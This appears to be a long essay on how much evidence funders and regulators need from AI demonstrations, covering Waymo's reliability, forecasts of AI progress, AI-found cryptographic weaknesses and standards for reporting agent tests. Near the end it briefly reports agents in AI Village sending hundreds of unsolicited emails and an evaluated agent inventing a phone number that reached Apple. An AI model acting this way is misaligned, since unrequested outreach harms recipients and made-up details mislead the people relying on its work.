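| The model leads on benchmarks | Near-equals on Epoch's index were 17 points apart at work | Weak for choosing between close rivals |

The case that easy checking matters is the strongest because arithmetic supports it as well as examples. An employer who can tell good results from bad with little effort can use an agent that fails most of the time, since the failures waste only the agent's time and fees. If checking takes as long as doing the job, even an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time saves the employer no time, unless the employer skips the checks and accepts the errors in the other 5 per cent.

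The same job can also have some features that help and others that hinder. The policy wording clearly defines success for the insurer's claims agent, and the insurer's experienced staff could supervise it. But customers will complain about only some of its mistakes. A customer underpaid by £400 for a burst pipe may notice, but one overpaid by £400 will probably keep quiet, so the insurer cannot rely on customers to find the errors that cost it money.

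## Where does the comparison with mechanical engineering break down?

Fulton started his steamboat service on the Hudson 24 years after Jouffroy's boat steamed up the Saône, and several people lost a lot of money in between. An insurer that took steamboats as its guide might wait twenty years before buying an AI agent to handle claims. The wait could be much shorter for software, which needs no boiler or hull. But like steam engines, AI systems cost money to run, break down under strain and have to fit into other people's work.

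### From first showing to ordinary use

| What people saw | First showing | Ordinary use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steamboat | Lyon, 1783 | Fulton's service on the Hudson, 1807 | 24 years |
| Translation by computer | New York, 1954 | Free translation on the web, 1997 | 43 years |
| A truck driving itself on roads | Carnegie Mellon University, 1986 | Driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix, 2020 | 34 years |
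| An app that shops by itself | Nate's test purchases, 2020 | OpenAI's Dots, for $20 a month, 2026 | 6 years |
| AI talking about live video | Google's edited Gemini video, 2023 | A feature of Google's phone app, 2025 | Under 2 years |
| AI solving open mathematical problems | The mistaken Erdős claim, 2025 | Hundreds of solutions by October 2026 | 1 year |

The delays for shopping, live video and mathematics begin with misleading claims made before the systems could do what people thought they had seen. Even so, these delays are far shorter than those for steamboats, translation and driverless cars.

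Recent AI seems to have developed quickly partly because people start counting late. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has argued for years that people expect new technology too soon. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* traces today's language models back to a mathematical model of a neuron published in 1943, and counts about sixty years of research before they appeared. But anyone can lengthen a delay by choosing an earlier start. The steamboat's development could be dated from Newcomen's engine, or even from Hero's aeolipile. The later start is more useful to a funder, because she wants to know how long she will wait after the demonstration in front of her.

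Driverless cars are the best argument for patience after a successful demonstration. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about an early ride in one. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, took him around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

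Growth has been much faster since. By September 2026, Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In January of that year, Brooks had written that Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year. Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

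In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Brooks is right that the fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. But its present size is a poor guide to how long wider adoption will take, because a business that grows by half each year gets about 58 times as large in ten years.

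Progress in mathematics was much faster. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, the best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two sets of problems differ slightly, but that cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points in 14 months.

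A high score on problems with known answers did not guarantee anything useful. The writer Benjamin Todd had expected a larger gap between answering such problems and having new ideas. But in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Formally validating that result could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Checking a proof can be slow, but any mathematician can then use it without first having to build a factory, get a licence or retrain staff.

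### Claims that came true later

Investors in Nate paid for an app that was supposed to shop by itself, but people in a call centre placed the orders. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. So software can now do what Nate's founder told investors it could do in 2020, though perhaps not with the 93 to 97 per cent success rate he quoted.

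Google's Gemini video made typed prompts and still pictures look like a live conversation. The ability it appeared to show became available even sooner, in 2025, when Google let people point a phone camera at something and talk to Gemini about it.

The developer embedding-shapes, who had shown that the code for Cursor's AI-built browser would not compile, later built a much smaller browser alone with a single agent. It used no outside Rust components, though it relied on the computer's operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) reports opening his blog in it and finding everything in the right place except for one missing picture. This browser was therefore better evidence than Cursor's own demonstration for much of what Cursor wanted people to believe.

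Earlier that month Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He now expects a small team using AI to build one good enough for everyday use by then.

People often treat an exposed fake as a sign that the thing cannot be done. But the exposure mostly just cancels the demonstration, which leaves a funder about where she was before she saw it. She does learn that this particular team had not succeeded, and she can work out how much that should matter. Suppose she thought there was a 30 per cent chance that automatic checkout was feasible, and that if it was, a start-up like Nate had a one in five chance of managing it. After learning that the start-up failed, her estimate should be:

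(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.26

It falls by only four points. If ten equally good teams had all tried independently and failed, it would fall to about 4 per cent. Honest failures by many capable teams are therefore much better evidence of impossibility than one fraud, however notorious.

The conservation of energy proved that Redheffer's and Keely's machines were impossible. The hidden crank and the hidden tubes did not prove this, and the law would have applied even if nobody had searched the buildings. No comparable law ruled out automatic checkout.

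A false claim does not mean that the real technology will follow, either. Ten years after Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's taxis still had people in the front seats or following in another car. He also notes that every company set up to sell the Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed train in a tube, has closed. The AI claims that came true within a few years were easier to fulfill because they did not require making software safe at 70 miles an hour or digging a tunnel.

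### Almost everyone expected too little

Predictions about AI give a broader check than a few famous claims. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

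| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
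| An AI solution to a problem as hard as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, but not yet formally validated |

Todd expected faster progress than most, but his forecasts were still too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread small numbers. If a score is doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is followed by 8, 16 and 32, but it is natural to expect 6 next.

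His result deserves limited weight because some of his forecasts were informal and others rushed. AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, so five misses are not five independent pieces of evidence. Other forecasters did well on some of the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The survey's forecasts were also close on most other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

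The results also depend on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks famous public predictions and finds that only one of the five settled so far came true. The failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and five predictions are a very small sample, but its tally is compatible with Todd's. If something promised in six months often takes 18, most bold predictions will miss their dates even while most cautious forecasters expect progress to be slower than it is.

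The most accurate forecasts were about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and he says there have been none. So people underestimated what AI systems would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them, but not how quickly the economy would change. A funder who revises her capability forecasts upwards has much less reason to raise her profit forecasts.

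### Performance, competence and the next nine

In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) explains why a demonstration of AI can mislead even a careful viewer. Everyone learns to guess what else a person can do from seeing them do one task well. This works because human abilities tend to occur together, but it goes wrong with machines, which can do a task well without the related abilities a person would have.

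The 1954 translation demonstration is a clear example. A person who can translate the Russian for "Starch is produced out of potatoes" into English can certainly also translate the Russian for "Is starch produced out of potatoes?", but the computer's designers had included no questions. The audience saw the machine translate sentences and credited it with the competence of a translator.

Karpathy's argument is about reliability. A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one "nine", one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. A good demonstration needs only the first nine, but in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, which he calls a "march of nines". He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, with more still to go.

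The number of nines is

nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

By this measure, the insurer's worse agent, which makes one error in 50 claims, has 1.7 nines, and its better agent, which makes one in 5,000, has 3.7. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, adding those two nines to the worse agent would take three to five years.

Karpathy gives no data for his rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work, and the work could easily rise. Engineers fix the common faults first, which leaves the rarer ones. To collect a hundred examples of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 drives, they need about 100,000 drives, and for a fault ten times rarer they need about a million. The work stays constant only if the fleet grows or the engineers find an easier way to produce rare events, such as simulation.

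How many nines Waymo has reached depends on what counts as a failure. In the third quarter of 2026 its cars in California gave 4.08 million rides and made 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped them. Even if every stop was on a different ride, 96 per cent of rides finished without one, which is about 1.4 nines. Over the same period the cars had 201 collisions, counting any contact however slight. That is about one for every 20,000 rides, or more than four nines.

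Waymo could therefore open to the public long before its cars could drive without human help, because when they fail they usually stop and request help, which a person can give. Karpathy suspected that Waymo still relied on people, saying of the missing driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he knew nothing specific about how Waymo works. According to Brooks, the company has people who advise the cars, others who answer calls from passengers, and gig workers who go out to shut doors left open.

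The remote staff are a milder version of hidden labour, since the cars do most of the driving. But they affect Waymo's running costs, and Hubbard found no sign of quick improvement, as the cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit.

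### What is different about software

Patel put three objections to Karpathy. Driverless cars took so long partly because engineers had to teach them to recognise their surroundings and react sensibly to surprises, whereas today's models start with much of that understanding. A car also has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can use. And each additional driverless taxi requires another car, while another copy of a model costs very little. Karpathy was not sure about the first objection, because he thought language models still had many gaps. He accepted most of the rest, and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

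AI has reached so many people so fast because it is easy to copy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Steamboats could not have spread that fast, because somebody had to build each one.

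Brooks replies that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely. His example is Linux, an operating system begun in 1991. Every computer science student knew of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Copying it cost nothing, but businesses had to change how they worked, and many waited to see how it worked for others.

Both can be right, because people can use a chatbot without reorganising anything. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than most forecasters had expected, but it is a small share for something with 700 million weekly users.

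Copying also has a drawback. A weak joint in one of Savery's boilers endangered one mine, whereas a fault in a model exists in every copy. But rare faults in a widely used model show up quickly, while Karpathy's team had to wait for cars to drive enough miles to expose them. If 700 million people each give the model one task a week, a fault that appears once in a million tasks will appear about 700 times a week, although somebody still has to notice it.

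The range of tasks that one model can do also weakens Brooks's argument about competence. The Georgetown program could translate only the kinds of sentence its designers had prepared for, so a success was almost no evidence that it could translate other kinds. When a general model does a job it wasn't specifically trained for, it probably has some of the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the same job. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Nine years later Claude moved Bun's half a million lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

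But AI systems' bundles of abilities still differ from human ones. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from simple errors in a long piece of work. Newer models have probably filled some of those gaps, but a buyer still can't assume, as she could with a person, that a system that does the hard part of a job can also do the easy part.

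Fixing a fault in a machine usually means redesigning and rebuilding a part, but an AI agent can improve overnight when its maker replaces the model inside it. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in well under a year, partly thanks to better tools. A fault in today's system is therefore weak evidence that next year's will have it. The new model may also be worse at something the old one did well, so a buyer who tested the old one has to test again.

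Testing is cheap enough to make that reasonable. Jouffroy could not afford to take his boat to Paris for a second run, but the insurer could give an agent 200 old claims in an afternoon and compare its answers with the correct ones. An agent that gets one claim in fifty wrong would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting all 200 right, while the better agent would have a 96 per cent chance. The insurer would therefore learn far more from that afternoon than it did from the burst-pipe demonstration. The test would not expose people hidden behind the software, like those Nate's investors discovered, and it works less well for a job such as research planning, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

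Steam engineers, though, had an easier time predicting the effects of scale. Anybody with the right formula could calculate the stress in Savery's full-sized engine from a model a tenth as large. De Garay could have used the cube rule, if he had known it, to work out how many men a faster ship would need. There is no such formula for predicting what will happen when an AI agent moves from a small task to a large one.

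Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it predicts text, but these do not give its success rate on a particular job. The usual calculation for long tasks assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are permanent, and neither is true of real projects. Carlini's compiler became hard to repair at about 100,000 lines, while Bun, more than five times larger, was completed with its tests passing. Either result alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the other.

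### Where the comparison still holds

Robots still have all the problems of older machines. Suppose a company builds a walking robot twice as tall as its prototype, with the same shape and materials. It weighs eight times as much and its centre of gravity is twice as high, so it releases 16 times as much energy when it falls over. The safety of standing beside a small robot is therefore very little evidence that standing beside a large one is safe. Brooks notes that many makers are now building light robots, which cannot carry much or hold up an elderly person who stumbles, even though elderly care is one of the main reasons they give for building humanoid robots.

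In January 2026 Brooks wrote that whenever companies showed robots handling objects in front of a live audience, people were controlling them remotely. In July he added that nobody had yet shown a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. The homes in the videos are film sets with wide, clear floors. Brooks sells a different kind of robot, a wheeled one for warehouses, so he has an interest in the argument. But he also lists what a convincing demonstration would have to include, so any company that could meet those requirements could prove him wrong with one video.

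Brooks (2025) is more hopeful about robots in general. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, he calls this a golden age for putting them to work, because makers of other products have driven down the price of parts. Phones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, and electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries. Fulton benefited similarly from Watt's engine, which others had spent decades improving for other purposes.

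A copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, but every task it does uses chips and electricity, so running costs matter for AI as fuel did for steam engines. Brooks points out that the largest models take up more than a terabyte of memory, far too much for a phone or a cheap robot, so they have to run in data centres. The agent that published an iPhone app at first spent money at a rate of about $307,000 a year just to check whether Apple had replied. Within days it changed its own routine and cut that rate by more than nine-tenths, to about $26,000 a year, although most of what it saved was plain waste. By comparison, Watt's engine, which cut fuel use to a quarter, came more than sixty years after Newcomen's.

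Fitting a machine into ordinary life can take as much work as building it. People have stopped Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy asks what the equivalent will be in other kinds of work. He also asks how the law and insurance will adapt. A demonstration doesn't reveal some of these problems. A passenger can have a perfect ride without learning that the car may drive almost as far empty. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Rides can also go wrong. When Brooks took a Waymo home in August, he spent more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support, and the car then left him somewhere other than his home.

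On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service, and three days later it said it was updating the whole fleet to cross junctions more decisively during power cuts.

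A software update is a much quicker repair than a new boiler. But Captain Aguirre would have recognised the fault, since he wanted to know whether de Garay's men could keep going for three hours. Each car had a reasonable way to handle a rare problem as long as only a few cars had it at once, so a test with one car at one dark junction would have gone well. An insurer's claims agent could fail in the same way if a hard frost burst thousands of pipes in one night and the agent referred every unusual claim to the same twelve people.

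## How much proof should a funder or a regulator ask for?

An insurer could test a claims agent for years and still not know how it would handle a hard frost. At some point it has to decide whether to use the agent anyway. How much evidence it needs depends on what it would lose by adopting an agent that fails or rejecting one that works.

### What each mistake costs

By the same reasoning as the café owner's, an investor who will lose £10 million if a project fails and make a profit of £30 million if it succeeds should pay only if the chance of success, *p*, is high enough:

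*p* > 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

A regulator's calculation can be very different. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of harm if criminals acquired a new AI capability. The regulator pays the £1 million whether or not they acquire it, so the safeguard is worth having if the chance that they will is more than 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. If the safeguard would prevent only £25 million of harm, the threshold is 4 per cent.

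The travel company that thought 20 per cent of agents were reliable should have raised its estimate to only 22 per cent after a recording picked from twenty runs, but to 70 per cent after a live success. An investor with a 25 per cent threshold should therefore invest after the live run but not after the recording. A regulator with a 2 per cent threshold should have acted before seeing either, because 20 per cent was already ten times its threshold.

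A demonstration matters more to a regulator if the capability seemed unlikely beforehand. Starting from 1 per cent, the same live success would raise the estimate to nearly 9 per cent, which is high enough to justify the safeguard but far too low for the investor. The recording would raise it only to 1.1 per cent, which is too low for either. So even a regulator with a very low threshold needs to know whether somebody picked the best run.

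Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A rule that will be hard to repeal may stay in force even if it doesn't work. It therefore costs much more than its first year's budget and needs stronger evidence than a rule the regulator can drop next year.

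### The attack on HAWK

People who design and use cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, faced several decisions of this kind in 2026. Large quantum computers, if they can be built, could break many current methods, so governments want organisations to switch to "post-quantum" replacements. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK, an experimental post-quantum method for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was relying on it yet.

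On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to break a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from one researcher who didn't specialize in this kind of cryptography.

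HAWK's designers withdrew it the next morning, about 17 hours after the public announcement. Qtonic Quantum (2026) warns against treating those 17 hours as the time they took to evaluate the attack, since Anthropic had told them about it in June.

The designers could have made HAWK secure again by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have removed the efficiency that made it attractive. NIST also had other candidates. Dropping HAWK therefore did very little harm to future users, whereas standardising a weak signature scheme could have harmed them a great deal, so NIST would have been justified in dropping it on much weaker evidence.

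Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. That makes the model's achievement seem like a smaller advance, but HAWK was just as weak regardless of who found the flaw.

The evidence was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the attack on a test key. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. Anthropic's other main result that day was an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The model took a week to find it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, because the attack is far too slow to run.

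### The lattice results

On 16 November Anthropic sent members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, some new results on lattice cryptography. This family of methods underlies the US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA, an older method that protects much of the internet.

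Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. Three supported the security of lattice methods, and the fourth described a new attack for quantum computers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a mathematical breakthrough "is not necessarily a cryptographic break". CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the US standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond anyone's reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that lattice cryptography remained unbroken.

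The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It still advised organisations to continue moving to the post-quantum standards, although those standards had just begun to look a little weaker. Organisations that delay will keep using older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to switch faster.

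Waiting for someone to demonstrate a large quantum computer before replacing current encryption would be a mistake. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital needs eight years to replace its systems and must keep each patient's records secret for 15 years. A record encrypted on the old system's last day must stay secret for the next 15 years, so a code-breaking machine that arrived at any time in the next 23 years could expose records the hospital still has to protect. By the time the hospital saw such a machine working, the stolen records would be readable.

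Preparing has risks too. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says the NSA's haste surprised him because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. CIRG suggests limiting this risk by combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing within a decade, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. An AI system that is good at attacking one method may also be good at attacking the other, so the real figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 10 per cent.

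### Can someone stage a warning?

A company can profit from a frightening demonstration as well as from an impressive one. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to a caption in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the company's shares rose by more than 15 per cent eleven days later, when the rumours were at their height. Walsh (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* that security staff had to drop other work to answer questions about the scare.

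Low thresholds make this problem worse, because it takes little evidence to persuade a regulator who acts on a 2 per cent chance. The cost of false alarms also adds up. If 100 warnings each have a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the regulator spends £1 million on each, it will spend £100 million to prevent an average of £50 million of harm.

The evidence that Anthropic staged this particular warning is weak. Anthropic gave the results to outside experts and the government before publishing them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it also said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, though they lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. The wildest claims came from other people. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from misreading a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.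 Blaze (2026), a cryptographer who has many criticisms of Anthropic, replied that cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries.

Anthropic's motives matter less here than they would for a product demonstration, because a computer had checked the proofs and the panel had worked out what they meant for the standards. A regulator can ask someone with no stake in a warning to check it, as a buyer should with a sales demonstration.

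Sometimes outsiders cannot check the evidence. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not say which systems were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the people who could explain the danger are staying quiet while everyone else panics. But officials have a good reason to keep an attack secret until organisations have protected themselves. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, according to a news report quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. This makes it less likely that the threat was invented, although both governments may be relying on the same information.

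An organisation can still respond sensibly to a warning it can't check by choosing measures it would want anyway, such as listing the cryptography it uses and designing its systems so that it can swap one method for another. Drastic measures need more proof. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has also shut down AI cryptography research at the labs. Such a ban could prevent defenders from learning about weaknesses that attackers will find for themselves, so the same warning may be far too weak to justify it.

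### What to ask

Charles V's officials tested de Garay's paddle wheels without any theory of probability, but their questions work well for AI.

| Question | What the officials examined | What to ask about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Size of task | Whether wheels that moved a small ship could move a large one | Is the task shown as long and as varied as the real job? |
| Sustained effort | Whether the men could last three hours | Does it still work after a week, or when demand suddenly rises? |
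| Number of helpers | The forty or fifty men at the wheels | Who prepares, corrects or approves its work, including people off-site? |
| Interference with other work | Guns, anchors, sails and the ship's boat | What will staff and other software have to do differently? |
| Cost per unit | 150 ducats for each device, plus the men | What does one acceptable result cost, including failures and checking? |
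| Independent witnesses | Whether trustworthy experts were on board | Did outsiders choose the tasks, and can they publish what they find? |
| Number of attempts | Not a problem, since every trial needed a ship and a crew | How many runs were there, and what happened in the others? |
| Overlap with training data | No equivalent | Could the model have learned this task, or its answer, in training? |
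| Access to logs | No equivalent, so they relied on letters | Can the buyer read a full record of what the system did? |

The last three questions arise because AI systems run on computers. A developer can hold twenty secret trials of an AI system and report only the best, which de Garay could not have done with his ship. The system may also have memorised the test cases during training. The insurer can reduce this second problem by testing the claims agent on unpublished claims from the insurer's own files, preferably ones settled after the model's training ended. The insurer can also check logs of each trial, whereas Charles V's officials had to reconstruct each trial from the memories of people who had been there.

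Some people involved in the 1542 trials also thought carefully about how to test the device. Rabaey reports that the Marquis of Mondéjar suggested a short trial first, followed by several days of trials if it went well. The Marquis also pointed out that buying a ship for the purpose would be a small risk, because the Emperor could sell it afterwards. De Garay asked for a large ship for several days so he could run it loaded and empty, against the wind and against the current, and show how the wheels could be removed.

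A seller who asks for a harder test gives the buyer some reassurance, since someone who knew the machine was fragile would avoid one. But the request proves only that the seller is sincere, and de Garay sincerely believed that 36 men could replace 144 rowers.

### Six recommendations for reporting a test

Kapoor and colleagues looked at published open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked something a reader would need to interpret it. They make six recommendations.

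Evaluators should first say which capability they are measuring and what a success would imply. They should let people help the agent past incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how. Deciding which obstacles are incidental takes judgement. For example, the team chose not to count a software crash against their own app-publishing agent.

Evaluators should also study the agent's logs and publish them. Outsiders can then check the evaluators' claims about the run, even though they can't repeat it exactly. A long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so even a careful reader will miss things.

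The fourth recommendation is to monitor the agent while it works, perhaps with a second agent. In a project called AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues admit they didn't notice their own agent's invented phone number until Apple already had it.

They also recommend rehearsing, to find faults in the setup, and reporting the cost, because agents often do better with a larger budget. Cost and success rate are most useful together. An agent that succeeds four times in ten at $50 an attempt costs $125 per success, while one that succeeds nine times in ten at $180 an attempt costs $200. The first agent is better value if failures are harmless and easy to spot.

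A dishonest seller could run the agent twenty times, present the best run and call the other nineteen rehearsals. Evaluators should therefore report how many rehearsals there were, how far each one got and what they changed afterwards. A seller has less reason than a researcher to follow these practices voluntarily, so a buyer may need to require them in the contract.

### How ready is the technology?

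NASA has to decide whether a device is ready to go on a spacecraft, where nobody can repair it. In the 1970s it began grading technologies on a scale of readiness levels, which now has nine steps. The scale might apply to the insurer's claims agent as follows.

| Level | NASA's meaning, in brief | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers find that models can extract facts from documents |
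| 2 | Application proposed | The firm describes how an agent could settle claims |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A trial version reads a few simple claims correctly |
| 4 | Parts work in the laboratory | The parts work together on invented claims |
| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | They work on copies of real claims |
| 6 | Prototype works in realistic conditions | The whole agent processes a large batch of old claims |
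| 7 | Prototype works in actual use | It handles new claims, and staff approve every payment |
| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | The final version passes the insurer's acceptance tests |
| 9 | System proven in service | It has worked through a winter of burst pipes |

The firm's four-minute demonstration would put the agent at about level 4 or 5, depending on whether the claim was real. The level is more useful than "it works" because it shows which tests remain. But the steps are not equal in size, and an agent can stay at level 7 for years. The scale also doesn't measure profit. John Fitch's steamboat carried paying passengers for a whole summer, which would earn it a very high level, but it lost money.

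In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues published a version of the technology readiness levels for machine learning. At each level, a team records what it has tested, what data it used and what could go wrong, and reviewers decide whether the system can move up. A system can also move back down, which matters more for AI than for a rocket part. If the claims agent has reached level 9 and the firm then replaces the model inside it, the agent may need to repeat the tests for level 6.

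Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021) point out that an AI system's readiness level depends on how broad a task people have in mind. An agent might be at level 9 for insurance claims about burst pipes in ordinary houses, but at level 4 for household claims in general. A seller can easily quote level 9 while describing an agent that handles all household claims.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has argued since the late 1990s that the armed forces should bring a technology to readiness level 7 before designing a weapon around it. In a 2006 review of major weapons programmes, it found that development costs had risen by about 5 per cent on average in programmes that started with mature technologies, and by about 35 per cent in those that did not.

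Immaturity may not have caused the whole difference, because the most ambitious programmes are more likely to start with immature technology and might have overrun anyway. An investor should still allow for a similar overrun. If the £10 million project cost 35 per cent more, the investor would stand to lose £13.5 million or gain £26.5 million, and the threshold would rise from 25 to 34 per cent.

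### Paying in stages, offering prizes and hiring auditors

Funders can also change what a mistake costs them. Suppose the investor thinks the £10 million project has a 20 per cent chance of success, which is too low. The inventor agrees to take £2 million first and the other £8 million only after passing a test. A sound project always passes, and a hopeless one passes one time in ten. A hopeless project now costs the investor £2 million nine times out of ten and £10 million the other time, or £2.8 million on average, so the threshold falls to

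*p* > 2.8 / (2.8 + 30) = 8.5%

At 20 per cent, the project has become a good investment, although nothing about the technology has changed.

Staged payment works only if the test is hard for a hopeless project to pass. An inventor who needs the next payment has a strong incentive to finish the easy parts first and put off the part that might fail. Delays between stages also harm a project. Rabaey reports that in September 1541 de Garay complained that he had lost three months waiting for 200 ducats, and that the few craftsmen remaining in Málaga would leave unless somebody gave them work. The following March he wrote that he had earned less than a ship's carpenter.

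A prize can bring a lot of progress, and the funder pays only for success. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course, and the best entry travelled about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

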